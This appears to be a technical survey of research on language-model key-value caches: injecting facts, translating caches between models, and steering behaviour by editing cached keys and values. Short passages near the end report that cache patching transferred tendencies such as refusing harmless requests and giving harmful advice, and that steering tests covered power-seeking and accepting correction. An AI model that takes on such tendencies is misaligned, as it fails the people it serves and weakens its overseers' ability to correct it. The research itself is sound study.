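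Other systems do the chaining outside the model. *Prometheus Mind* follows the links in code and injects only the final answer. It failed on the question about Alice's colleague because one of its adapters treated "Alice's colleague" as a name. *Knowledge Capsules* (Ju, Weng and colleagues, 2026) runs each fact through the frozen model as a short sentence and stores the resulting cache. It reports better answers to multi-step questions than with ordinary retrieval. But a graph search selects the linked facts, and the prompt also includes the sentences they came from, so the gain can't be attributed to the injected pairs alone.

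Language models can combine facts without writing out intermediate steps when those facts are in the prompt. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three large models answered at least 94% of questions that required up to three linked facts, even though the prompt also contained 16 misleading chains. When they had to recall the facts from training, they answered only 37% to 64% of questions that required two. The model reads encoded facts through attention, as it does the prompt, but each fact has been compressed into one vector and encoded separately from the others. Running the same questions with KBLaM's key-value pairs in place of the text would show how much of the ability to combine facts remains.

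## Can one model pass its internal state into another's attention?

A model cannot use another model's cache without translation. The two models may split the same text into different tokens, have different numbers of layers, and divide keys and values among different numbers of heads. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each storing 1,024 numbers per token for keys, while Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers, each storing 128. Even caches of the same shape don't match, because separately trained models represent the same content along different directions. KVComm avoids most of these mismatches by sharing selected layers between models with compatible structures.

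Some systems use the translated cache in place of the text, so the receiver can take over a long conversation without processing it again. Others also give the receiver the text and use the sender's cache as a supplement.

### Cache-to-Cache

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, first tested whether a cache can become more useful without getting longer. They gave a model worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' keys and values and kept only the question's. Accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 58.4% without examples and 63.4% with the examples still in the cache. The question's keys and values therefore carried most of the examples' benefit.

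Their system, C2C, is meant to get a similar improvement from a second model. Both models process the same question. To match the tokens, C2C turns each receiver token back into text and splits that text with the sender's tokenizer. If this produces several tokens, C2C keeps the one that covers the most characters. It then pairs the layers from the top down. With a 36-layer sender and a 28-layer receiver, layer 28 of the receiver is paired with layer 36 of the sender, layer 27 with layer 35, and so on, leaving the sender's lowest eight layers unused.

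At each receiver layer n, a small trained network called a fuser joins the two caches for each token, projects the result into the receiver's format and reweights it head by head. C2C adds the output to the receiver's own cache:

new cacheₙ = Cₙ + gₙ × Fₙ(Cₙ, Sₙ)

Here Cₙ is the receiver's cache, Sₙ is the sender's cache at the paired layer, and gₙ is a gate. The gate can take intermediate values early in training but ends up at 0 or 1, so each layer either receives the sender's information or keeps its original cache. Training adjusts only the fusers and gates, to make the receiver better at predicting the responses in 500,000 general conversations.

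Fu and colleagues report that C2C's average accuracy is 6.4% to 14.2% higher than that of the individual models, and about 3.1% to 5.4% higher than when the sender writes an analysis for the receiver to read. C2C was also 2.5 times as fast as this text route on average. In one timing test with two small models, the text route took 1,596 milliseconds per question, including 1,312 to write the analysis, while C2C took 445. The accuracy comparison with the text route favours C2C somewhat, because only C2C has a trained component.

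### A linear map within a model family

Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, found that much simpler translation can work between models of the same family. Their method has no gradient training, and the receiver never processes the text. It fits a separate linear map for the keys and for the values of each receiver head:

1. Run 500 web texts of 1,024 tokens through both models and save the caches.
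2. Undo the rotary encoding on both models' keys, so that position doesn't affect the fit.
3. For each receiver layer, choose the sender layers that best predict its keys and values, and join their vectors.
4. Fit the map by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights.

If X holds the sender's vectors and Y the receiver's, with one row per token and the averages removed, the weights are

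W = (XᵀX + 0.01 I)⁻¹ XᵀY

The penalty keeps the solution stable when the chosen sender layers carry overlapping information. When the system applies the map, it rotates the predicted keys to match their positions in the receiver. Leaving out the rotation lowered MMLU accuracy from 78.1% to 25.8%, about what guessing would give.

When Qwen3-14B sends its cache to Qwen3-32B, one sender layer explains 56% of the variance in the receiver's keys and 32% of the variance in its values. Using several sender layers raises these to 79% and 65%. The next table shows how much of its normal accuracy the receiver kept when using a translated cache, averaged over five benchmarks. The third column subtracts the score expected from guessing, and the last column gives the result on GSM8K alone.

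| Sender → receiver | Accuracy kept | Kept above chance | GSM8K accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B → 32B | 97.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3 8B → 32B | 87.5% | 80.7% | 68.8% |
| Ministral 3 3B → 8B | 76.2% | 65.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 72.8% | 62.9% | 18.2% |
| Ministral 3 3B → 14B | 44.2% | 14.7% | 3.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B → 14B | 41.6% | 11.1% | 1.6% |

Four of the six pairs thus keep 73% to 98%. But the averages hide large losses in mathematics, where small errors can build up over a long answer. The 70B Llama model keeps only 18.2% of its GSM8K accuracy, so it solves fewer than a fifth of the problems, which is almost certainly worse than the 8B sender would do alone. Handing over the cache saves time for that pair, but it would defeat the purpose of switching to a larger model for mathematics.

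Across twelve tests (the six pairs in both directions), the share of key variance the linear map explained had almost no relation to accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. An error in a key matters little if no query points in the error's direction. The similarity between the attention outputs from the translated cache and the normal ones predicted accuracy better, though the correlation was only 0.57. On the two failing Ministral pairs, replacing the linear map with an MLP raised the share of HellaSwag accuracy kept from 68.0% to 92.3% on one pair and from 58.7% to 95.5% on the other. The linear maps had fitted the web texts but worked poorly on HellaSwag's text.

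With 32,000 tokens, translating from the 14B to the 32B Qwen model took 0.28 seconds, compared with 6.98 seconds for normal prefill. All six model pairs have the same number of key-value heads and the same head width. Heo and colleagues didn't test models from different families. *BridgeKV* (2026) found that purely linear maps between models degrade sharply, so it adds a small nonlinear branch to correct them.

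### Different families and newer architectures

Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues (2026) found in *Swarm Telepathy* that a linear map did much worse between model families than within one. Across 17 benchmarks, it averaged 59.9% between two Qwen3 models but 30.5% from Qwen3-4B to Llama 3 8B. Their own translator, SwaT, scored 72.3% and 63.5% respectively. SwaT is a transformer with about 300 million parameters, and each pair of models needs a separate one. To handle different tokenizers, it locates every token by the characters it covers, so unlike C2C, it doesn't have to drop any sender tokens.

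Alabdulkareem and colleagues had the sender read a document, then gave the receiver either a written summary or a translated cache compressed to about the same number of tokens. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the cache scored 15 to 19 points higher than the summary for each of three pairs of models. From Qwen3-4B to Llama 3 8B, the average was 57.8 with the cache and 42.9 with the summary. SwaT had trained on examples from four of the seven benchmarks, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

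SwaT also starts from the receiver's own embeddings of the text, so it could rebuild part of the cache without using the sender's. Two further tests suggest that the sender's cache matters. SwaT trained only on English, yet passing Chinese exam questions through Qwen raised Llama's score from 51.2% to 65.1%, most of the way to Qwen's 69.7%. In the other test, a Gemma model captioned pictures, and a text-only Granite model answered questions about them. Granite scored 21.1% using the captions' text and 41.6% using their translated caches. Gemma itself scored 34.2%, so SwaT's training probably also helped Granite give answers in the expected form.

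In *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) use several translators and choose among them for each token. Across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, the receivers kept 95.0% of their normal accuracy on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

*Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (Kvedaras and Rasymas, 2026) translates the compressed vectors and fixed-size states that many newer models store in place of ordinary keys and values. A linear map can translate the compressed vectors token by token. The system copies a fixed-size state with a small correction when both models' states have the same shape. If the sender has no such state, the system builds one by running the receiver's update rule over predicted inputs.

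Their main result was a large improvement in exact recall. When they hid a specific detail in texts of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, a receiver with a translated cache recalled it 9% of the time. Recall rose to 99% when they identified each original token from the sender's lowest layer and gave the translator the receiver's embedding of that token. The translated vectors had apparently kept the text's general content but lost its exact words, much as KBLaM's encoded facts do.

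### Does the receiver use the message?

With the linear mapper, the receiver has no other copy of the context, so a good score shows that it used the sender's cache. In C2C, the receiver also reads the question, and the fuser takes the receiver's own cache as an input. The fuser could therefore learn to improve that cache while ignoring the sender's.

Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, test for this by giving the receiver a message that the sender produced for an unrelated question. If A_matched is accuracy with the right message, A_mismatched is accuracy with the unrelated one and A_alone is accuracy with no message, then

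system gain = A_matched − A_alone

pairing gain = A_matched − A_mismatched

The system gain measures how much the whole system helps. The pairing gain measures how much of that help depends on receiving the message for the current question. Wu and colleagues tested C2C on MMLU-Redux, a re-checked version of MMLU, and on two sets of science questions, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. They used the fuser that C2C's developers released, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender and Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver. They also used Qwen3-4B to test LatentMAS, which needs no training and passes caches between agents that play different roles.

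| Method and benchmark | System gain (points) | Pairing gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| C2C, MMLU-Redux | 12.29 | −0.47 |
| C2C, OpenBookQA | 13.40 | 0.00 |
| C2C, ARC-Challenge | 15.44 | 0.42 |
| LatentMAS, ARC-Challenge | 4.86 | 0.60 |

The pairing gain was also at most 0.60 points in a fifth test, LatentMAS on 200 GSM8K problems. So swapping in an unrelated message changed accuracy by no more than that in any of the five method-dataset pairs, even where the system gain reached 15.44 points.

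Wu and colleagues used the adapter-only test to look for the source of C2C's gain. For each question, they ran the fuser with messages from five other questions and gave the receiver the average of the five outputs. Averaging should cancel most of what is specific to any one message and leave the part that depends on the receiver's own input. The receiver kept 93% to 96% of the accuracy it had with the right message.

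On MMLU-Redux, the fuser may only be helping the model answer directly. Qwen3-0.6B alone scored 30.6% when it had to choose an option immediately and 45.2% when it could write a draft answer first. With C2C it scored 42.9%, so this help could account for the whole gain. It can't fully explain the result on OpenBookQA, where the model scored 52.6% with C2C and 44.6% after writing its own draft.

A near-zero pairing gain might be a fault of the released fuser, so Wu and colleagues trained their own with the original recipe and came within 0.44 points of the published scores. They then measured pairing gains on five benchmarks for three checkpoints of a Qwen fuser and for a fuser from Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen2.5-0.5B. Of the 20 confidence intervals, 13 included zero. The Llama fuser had positive gains with intervals that excluded zero on three benchmarks, the largest 2.80 points on OpenBookQA, so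 it probably did pass on a little content. C2C also gains little from a better sender. Replacing a 0.6B sender with an 8B one raised the sender's own accuracy by 29.85 points but the combined system's by only 3.54.

These results bear on *CacheGraft* (Lakshman, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which uses C2C to prepare documents in advance. A 4B and a 0.6B Qwen model both read each passage, the system stores the fused cache, and the small model later answers questions from that cache alone. This beat giving the small model the passage as text in 29 of 30 comparisons, 17 of them statistically significant. For example, on SQuAD, a reading test, with passages found by search, one automatic judge accepted 59.6% of the answers from the cache and 51.8% of those from text. The stored caches take up about a terabyte per 100,000 documents.

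This improvement may come from the fuser rather than from the larger model's reading of the passage. Lakshman and colleagues suggest that CacheGraft helps when the larger model has an advantage to pass on, but their results don't fit this well. With the correct passage supplied, the larger model scored 20.5 points higher than the small model on TriviaQA, a trivia test, and CacheGraft raised the small model's score by 3.2 points. On CovidQA, which asks about research on Covid-19, the larger model's lead was only 4.4 points, but the gain was 5.4. Fusing the small model's cache of each passage with the larger model's cache of a different passage would distinguish between the two explanations.

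### Sending a draft answer

Draft-KV, the system that Wu and colleagues propose, sends the sender's work on an answer instead of its reading of the question. The sender writes a draft of up to 512 tokens, which explains its reasoning briefly and ends with an answer. It then processes the question and draft together once more, and Draft-KV takes the draft's keys and values from four layers, before rotation. Two trained matrices per layer convert them to the receiver's format:

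K_message = K_sender W_K

V_message = V_sender W_V

For Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, each matrix maps 1,024 numbers to 128, so the eight matrices hold about 1.05 million parameters. C2C has 348 times as many. The receiver attends to the message through a separate attention branch at four of its layers. The branch reuses the receiver's frozen query and output matrices and ignores positions, and its output passes through gates that start at zero. Because the branch has its own softmax over the whole message, the two models' tokens do not need to be aligned.

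Training has three stages. In the first, the receiver learns to reproduce a hidden text from the message alone. In the second, it answers general requests with the help of the sender's drafts. In the third, it answers science questions from the training sets of ARC-Challenge and its easier companion, and the loss for each question is

N_matched + 0.1 × max(0, N_mismatched − N_alone − 0.1)

N is the average negative log-probability per token of the correct answer, so lower is better. The second term applies only when an unrelated message makes the correct answer clearly less likely than no message would. It limits the harm from a wrong message but doesn't directly reward a large pairing gain.

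That matters because the definitions imply

pairing gain = system gain + (A_alone − A_mismatched)

so a system can raise its pairing gain just by letting unrelated messages do more damage. When Wu and colleagues removed the second term from the loss, the pairing gain on ARC-Challenge rose from 45.90 to 47.02 points while accuracy with the right message fell by 0.59.

On MMLU-Redux, the 0.5B receiver scored 37.45% alone, 78.04% with messages from Qwen3-8B, and 36.40% with messages meant for other questions. Over 35 combinations of models and benchmarks, the correct messages raised the score by an average of 24.24 points over the receiver alone (the system gain) and 25.65 points over the receiver with mismatched messages (the pairing gain). Almost none of the pairing gain therefore came from mismatched messages lowering the receiver's score.

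The draft is essential. When Wu and colleagues trained a version with a 1.7B sender to send the question's keys and values instead, the pairing gain on MMLU-Redux fell from 28.23 points to 0.09. But the draft is also slow to produce. With the 8B sender, Draft-KV took 12.02 seconds per question, of which 11.87 went to writing the draft, while C2C took a tenth of a second. When both models are given the same question, the 8B model could answer it itself in the same time.

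### Combining or copying?

A large pairing gain shows that the receiver uses the message, but a receiver that simply copied the sender's answer would have one too. The sender's own score and the score with the draft as text help to tell copying from combining. On MMLU-Redux, with the same 0.5B receiver throughout, they were:

| Sender | Sender alone | Draft as text | Draft-KV | Unrelated message |
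|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.19% | 42.56% | 46.11% | 36.59% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 61.47% | 60.19% | 65.07% | 36.84% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.79% | 71.15% | 75.98% | 25.80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.04% | 72.05% | 78.04% | 36.40% |

Draft-KV's accuracy stays one to four points above the sender's. So most of the 40-point improvement with the 8B sender comes from passing on the sender's answers, and at most about 3 points could come from improving on them.

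Draft-KV's answers to individual questions also mostly agree with those of the 1.7B sender. On MMLU-Redux, Draft-KV got 96 of the sender's 3,462 correct answers wrong and corrected 299 of its 2,170 errors. On ARC-Challenge, it got 10 of 931 correct answers wrong and corrected 58 of 241 errors. Pure copying would correct none. Some corrections may be artefacts of scoring, since a draft cut off at 512 tokens can lack a final answer, whereas the receiver always chooses an option. But the receiver also seems to weigh the message against its own prediction. In five of the seven corrected examples that Wu and colleagues describe, it had answered correctly without any message. One question asked why grass was wet in the morning while the streets were dry. The receiver alone gave condensation, the correct answer, a probability of 0.99. The sender's draft wrongly concluded that it had rained, which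 lowered that probability to 0.51, but the receiver still chose condensation.

Draft-KV scored higher than the same draft given as text in 33 of the 35 combinations, by 5.85 points on average. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the draft's internal states hold information that its words don't. Training is at least as likely an explanation, because Draft-KV was trained to use drafts to answer multiple-choice questions, while the text version used an untrained receiver.

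The message may also carry little more than the letter of an option. In all three examples of unrelated messages that Wu and colleagues print, the receiver chose the letter that was correct for the other question. For example, after a message about a Chewbacca question whose answer was C, it chose C with 93% confidence when asked to solve 14 = w + 23. In the adapter-only test, messages averaged over five questions lowered accuracy below the receiver's own. Wu and colleagues argue that this rules out the letter explanation, but averaging five unrelated letters could also lower accuracy.

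The last column of the table is better evidence. With three of the four senders, the receiver scored 36% to 37%, close to its score without a message. If it always copied an unrelated letter, it would be right only about a quarter of the time. It may instead match the sender's answer against its own options and ignore the message when none matches. With the 4B sender it scored 25.80%, so blind copying remains possible there.

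Copying the sender can't explain the best results when each model holds different evidence. Wu and colleagues randomly split the supporting passages for HotpotQA questions between the two models and counted only exact answers. With the 8B sender, Draft-KV scored 42.48%, compared with 32.28% for the receiver alone, 35.21% for the sender alone and 34.59% for the draft sent as text. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a similar benchmark, Draft-KV beat the sender by only 1.9 points. Across 14 such combinations, it came first in seven and second in seven. With a weak sender, Qwen3-0.6B, the HotpotQA score fell to 21.91%, about ten points below the receiver alone. The average system gain was only 2.51 points, and most of the 13.49-point pairing gain came from unrelated messages lowering the score.

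Some of the printed examples show the receiver combining evidence from both models' passages. The scores alone can't establish this, because a receiver that only chose the better of two answers for each question could also beat both models. One example asked how many records the rapper behind the album *Thug Misses* had sold. The sender's passage identified the rapper as Khia, and the receiver's said that Khia had sold over 2 million records. The sender answered 20 million and the receiver alone answered 200,000, but with the message the receiver correctly answered 2 million. It could not have copied that figure from the sender, whose draft had it wrong. Wu and colleagues chose such examples from cases where the sender failed and Draft-KV succeeded, so the examples don't show how often the receiver combines evidence. No baseline gives one model all the passages, so the results also don't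 show how much of the possible benefit the message delivers.

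## Can edits to cached keys and values steer behaviour?

Editing cached keys or values can give a model a general tendency, such as reasoning step by step, rather than a particular fact or message. One method adds the average difference between two sets of examples to the cached keys or values. Another multiplies the keys or values of chosen tokens. These edits clearly change how a model writes and which instructions it follows, but their effect on accuracy is small and uneven, and ordinary text in the prompt often works as well or better.

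### Cache steering step by step

Belitsky and colleagues wanted models to write out their reasoning before answering. Their method, cache steering, works as follows:

1. Build pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same solved examples and end with the same new question, but one shows reasoning written by GPT-4o and the other shows only final answers.
2. Run each prompt through the model and save the key and value of its last token at every layer. In a chat model, this is usually the newline after the marker that opens the assistant's turn.
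3. Subtract the answer-only keys and values from the reasoning ones, and average the differences over 100 to 400 pairs.
4. Run prefill on a new question. At every layer, add the average differences, multiplied by chosen strengths, to the cached key and value of the token that plays the same role.
5. Generate the answer as usual.

The fourth step needs an extra token. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last prompt token, so editing that token's cached pair after prefill would be too late to affect that word. Belitsky and colleagues therefore append a neutral token, such as another newline. This new token attends to the edited pair, and the model predicts the first word from it.

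The method allows edits to both keys and values, but the main results come almost entirely from editing values. Belitsky and colleagues tuned the key and value strengths for each of six models on each of four benchmarks. In 23 of the 24 cases they set the key strength to zero, while the value strength ranged from 1 to 10.

### Accuracy, length and cost

The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, where accuracy rose from 74.32% to 79.27%. Accuracy rose in 20 of the 24 cases, and the changes ranged from −1.5 to +5.0 points. Averaged over the six models, which have between 360 million and 8 billion parameters, the changes in points were:

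| Benchmark | "Let's think step by step" | Activation steering | Cache steering | Cache steering and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | +1.1 | +0.7 | +2.6 | +2.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | +1.8 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +2.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | +2.3 | +0.4 | +1.6 | +3.2 |
| All four | +1.4 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +2.1 |

Overall, cache steering did about as well as adding one sentence to the prompt. Using both helped more than either alone, so their effects overlap only partly.

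These results come from runs in which the model always picked the most likely token. When it sampled tokens instead, with five answers per question, accuracy rose in only 14 of the 24 cases, and the average gain across all 24 was 0.6 points. Five of the six GSM8K scores fell. The standard deviation between samples ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 points, so many of the changes could be noise.

The effect on length is much clearer. On ARC-Challenge, the smallest model's answers grew from an average of 22 tokens to 315, and those of Llama-3.2-3B grew from 190 to 301. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B's answers grew only from 171 to 179. Belitsky and colleagues suspect that training had already taught the models to write out their reasoning on this well-known benchmark, which would also explain why accuracy barely changed.

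Longer reasoning does not guarantee a better answer. On PIQA, steering tripled the length of Llama-3.2-1B's answers but lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points. In one ARC-Challenge example, the model without steering correctly answered that windscreen wipers made driving safer in bad weather. With steering, it argued at length that wipers saved drivers from stopping and starting, then chose the option that they kept people from driving too fast.

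Cache steering helped the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 most on a subset of MATH, which consists of competition problems, raising its accuracy from 66.2% to 73.6%. The step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy to 62.7%, and the two together gave 65.0%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, cache steering and the prompt each raised accuracy from 40.4% to 44.9%, or nine more correct answers, and the combination reached 48.0%. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 93.5%.

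Cache steering beat activation steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream at every generated token, in 19 of the 24 cases. But Belitsky and colleagues gave cache steering more freedom. They edited the cache at every layer and tuned the number of examples, whereas they tried activation steering at one middle layer at a time, with three strengths and a fixed number of examples. Either difference could account for some of the advantage.

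Cache steering was also faster per token than activation steering. On an H100 GPU handling one question at a time, it took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as the unmodified model, while activation steering took about 15. But cache steering made answers longer, which added far more time than the edit itself. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 285 tokens per answer with cache steering and 160 without, so at the same speed per token, an answer takes 78% longer.

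### Which behaviours can a cache carry?

To test whether cache steering can also choose a style of reasoning, Belitsky and colleagues wrote reasoning in five styles for 20 questions and made one vector per style. They then applied each vector to 20 new questions with the smallest model. The intended style appeared in 95% of answers for numbered steps, 95% for chains of "if" and "therefore", 90% for analogies, 35% for stating a strategy before carrying it out, and 15% for labelled deductions. (The paper's appendix gives 50% and 10% for the last two.) The test measured only the form of the answers. With so few questions, the success rates are rough, but they show that the vectors differ in effect.

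Loos and Eberle (2026) studied a wider range of behaviours in *KV-Cache Patching*. They fine-tuned three models on 12 tasks with LoRA, then had each original model generate answers from its fine-tuned version's cache. Habits such as always replying in German or refusing harmless requests generally transferred, but skills such as extracting records in a fixed format mostly did not. Tendencies such as giving harmful advice transferred substantially, but often only when the transferred cache included the last prompt token.

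This supports the choice of that token for cache steering. It also suggests that cache edits mainly bring out behaviour a model can already produce, as Loos and Eberle propose for the effects they found. However, they replaced the whole prompt's cache with one from a trained model, which can carry far more information than an average vector added to one token.

### Does a one-time edit avoid compounding?

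Belitsky and colleagues argue that cache steering avoids the compounding that makes activation steering unstable, so it can safely edit every layer at once.

They are right about the stored pairs, which no later layer processes again, but not about the tokens that read them. At the first layer, the next token takes in part of the edited value, which changes the query it computes at the second layer. It reads another edited value there, and the same happens at each later layer. Suppose the token gives the edited pair 2% of its attention at each of 32 layers, and each edit adds 6 units to the value. Each layer then contributes 0.12 units, for a total of 3.84 if all the edits push in the same direction, not counting how the layers respond to the change. As with any write to the cache, later tokens read both the edited pairs and the altered pairs that this token stores.

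Cache steering may still be gentler than activation steering, which adds its full vector at every generated token. An edited key-value pair contributes only in proportion to the attention it receives, and that share usually falls as the answer grows and attention is spread over more tokens.

A one-time edit can still be too strong. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.2-1B scored highest, at 55.0%, with a value strength of 6. Above 8, it scored below 52%, worse than its 53.7% without steering. In the style test, half the answers meant to state a strategy got stuck repeating the word "Strategy", which Belitsky and colleagues attribute to oversteering. One could test their claim directly by feeding the same answer text through the steered and unsteered models and measuring how much the models' residual streams differ at each layer and token.

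### Steering with values alone

Pustovit edited only values, with the aim of making models write defensive code, which checks its inputs and handles errors. The steering direction came from 30 pairs of code examples with the same structure and variable names, one careful and one sloppy:

V* = V + α(V_good − V_bad)

Pustovit scored the answers to 15 coding tasks on a scale of 0 to 9 by counting defensive patterns, and called an answer coherent if its code was syntactically valid.

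| Strength α | Qwen3-8B score | Llama-3.1-8B score | Qwen3-8B coherent | Llama-3.1-8B coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.47 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 1.13 | 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1.60 | 2.47 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.0 | 1.93 | 2.33 | 100% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 0.40 | 1.93 | 20% | 100% |
| 5.0 | 0.00 | 1.33 | 27% | 93% |
| Guidance as text | 3.67 | 3.80 | – | – |

On both models, the best value edit gave about 43% of the improvement that text in the prompt gave. Qwen then collapsed as the edit's strength rose from 2 to 3, although the edit was again made only once and did not change the keys. Llama declined more gradually, so a strength that is safe for one model may be too high for another.

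Pustovit also combined the defensive direction with a second one for well-documented code. On Qwen, the defensive score was 1.27 with the defensive direction alone and 1.67 with both, which Pustovit reports as 131% retention. But in the earlier test, the defensive direction alone scored 1.93 at the same strength. That 0.66 difference between tests is larger than the apparent gain of 0.40 from combining, so we can conclude only that the two directions can work together without an obvious loss.

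The two directions are almost at right angles, which Pustovit gives as the reason they do not interfere, but their effects on behaviour overlap. On Llama, the defensive direction produced a higher documentation score than the documentation direction did (3.80 against 3.53), and the documentation direction produced the higher defensive score (1.93 against 1.87). Both may simply push the model towards careful code.

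### Facts and style in one cache

A cache can hold facts and a steering edit at the same time, but a strong edit makes the model worse at using the facts. Pustovit gave Qwen3-8B a cache of the correct paragraphs for 200 HotpotQA questions and shifted the cached values in the middle layers towards a formal, detailed style.

| Strength α | Formality score | Words per answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
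| 0 | 0.20 | 35 | 72.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 45 | 73.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 49 | 67.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.28 | 53 | 55.0% |
| 2.0 | 0.32 | 55 | 40.5% |

Without the paragraphs, the model answered 20.5% correctly, so steering at full strength removed more than 60% of the accuracy they added. Pustovit suggests that moderate steering is safe because the facts are stored in keys and values at every layer, while the style edit changes only the values in the middle layers. Those values also hold some of the facts, which would explain why a large edit lowers accuracy.

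Prompting with text again worked better. With both the paragraphs and the style instruction in the prompt, the model answered 77.5% of questions correctly and had a formality score of 0.26. Both results were better than those of any value edit that preserved accuracy.

Steering can also add new key-value pairs without changing the existing ones. In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn a written description, such as a personality trait or a checklist for solving problems, into keys and values and add them at selected layers. On a personality questionnaire, they scored each method by how far it moved the intended trait minus how far it moved the others. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.78 with the added pairs, 0.65 with a prompt and 0.19 with activation steering. Qwen3-30B scored higher with the prompt (0.36) than with the added pairs (0.27). When the models wrote freely, both results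 reversed: the prompt did better on Llama and the added pairs did better on Qwen. On university physics problems, Qwen scored 76.9% with added pairs, 75.4% with a prompt and 73.9% with neither. Added pairs came much closer to the performance of prompting than Pustovit's value edits did, perhaps because they keep a separate vector for each word of the description.

### Redirecting attention or adding content

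Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, compared steering vectors for queries and values, and proved that adding the same vector to every key does nothing. If *a* is that vector, each score becomes

q·(kⱼ + a) / √d = q·kⱼ / √d + q·a / √d

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. Adding a vector *b* to the query changes attention, because it shifts token j's score by b·kⱼ/√d, which differs between tokens. Adding a vector to every value shifts the head's output by that vector, since the attention weights sum to one. The proof does not rule out the key edits in cache steering, which change only one token's key.

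Torop and colleagues add their vectors at every token throughout generation, so their results concern which vectors to steer, not whether a single cache edit is enough. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B gave these results:

| Steering | Multiple choice: correct | Free answers: true and informative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 46.1% |
| Queries | 84.4% | 65.8% |
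| Values | 79.0% | 83.1% |
| Both | 84.4% | 80.7% |

Query steering did better than value steering when the prompt contained the correct option, but worse when the model had to produce an answer itself. Torop and colleagues suggest that query steering works well on multiple choice because it can direct attention to useful text already in the prompt. Value steering can add a direction that the prompt does not contain.

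Queries could be steered at three to eight times the strength of values before the answers degraded. One of the three DISCO versions came first in 13 of 16 tests across two models. The tests also covered power-seeking, wealth-seeking and willingness to accept correction. Counting the best of three versions gives DISCO some advantage, because each competitor had only one.

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) found that query steering can lower performance on ordinary tasks by taking attention away from tokens the tasks depend on. The paper's remedy is to remove the parts of the query change that cause this.

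### Scaling keys or values

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, successfully used a far larger change to keys than any work described above. They multiply the keys of an instruction's tokens by 100, which multiplies those tokens' attention scores by 100. A score of 0.1 becomes 10, which raises the token's attention weight about 20,000-fold relative to tokens outside the instruction, while a score of −0.1 becomes −10, which leaves the token with almost no weight. A larger multiplier would change little, which is consistent with Kang and Kim's finding that the multiplier acts like an on/off switch.

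The method keeps its output coherent by letting steering pick only tokens that were already likely without it. For each token, the model computes its ordinary prediction, then the steered one. It accepts the steered choice only if the ordinary prediction gave that token at least half the probability of the most likely token. Otherwise it tries again, steering half as many layers, and if every attempt fails it uses the ordinary prediction.

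On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 77.5% to 81.8%. Without the check, a fixed edit helped slightly when applied at one or two layers and did serious harm when applied at many. With the check in place, scaling the keys of random prompt tokens still gave 79.2%, so part of the gain may not depend on emphasising the instruction. The method generates about 16% fewer tokens per second than the unmodified model, and ranking the layers in advance increases the time to the first token from 0.03 to 1.16 seconds.

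*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scales values instead, to make a model obey the operator's system message when the user's message contradicts it. After prefill, the method finds the attention heads in which the user's instruction contributes more than the operator's to the model's first predicted token. In those heads, it multiplies the values of the operator's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25. The attention weights do not change, so boosting one instruction does not reduce the contribution of other tokens.

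In one test of conflicting instructions, this cache edit raised the share of answers in which Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the operator from 6.8% to 83.5%. The paper's best result was 92.0%, with a 70B model. The edit clearly beat prompting in this test, where adding a sentence that told the models to always follow the operator's instruction never got obedience above 32%. Editing every head instead of the chosen ones barely improved obedience and raised the share of repetitive, broken answers from 0.02% to 0.29%. A cruder version, which scales the two messages in full, lowered MMLU accuracy from 66.1% to 57.6% because it suppresses the user's message, which also contains the question. Suppressing that message less strongly kept MMLU accuracy at 64.2% and still raised obedience to 60.6%.

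### Are values safer to edit than keys?

| Study | Edits to keys | Edits to values |
|---|---|---|
| Pustovit | Adding a difference left 27% of answers coherent at strength 1.0 | Adding a difference left all answers coherent up to 2.0 on Qwen and 3.0 on Llama |
| Belitsky and colleagues (Llama-3.2-1B) | Up to 0.4 times a difference, on one token, did no clear harm | Best at 6 times a difference, harmful above 8 |
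| Kang and Kim | Multiplying by 100 helped, with a check on each word | Multiplying also helped, but less |
| Zeng and colleagues | – | Multiplying by 3.5 and 0.25 changed which instruction the model obeyed |
| Torop and colleagues | Adding one vector to every key has no effect | Adding one vector to every value works well |

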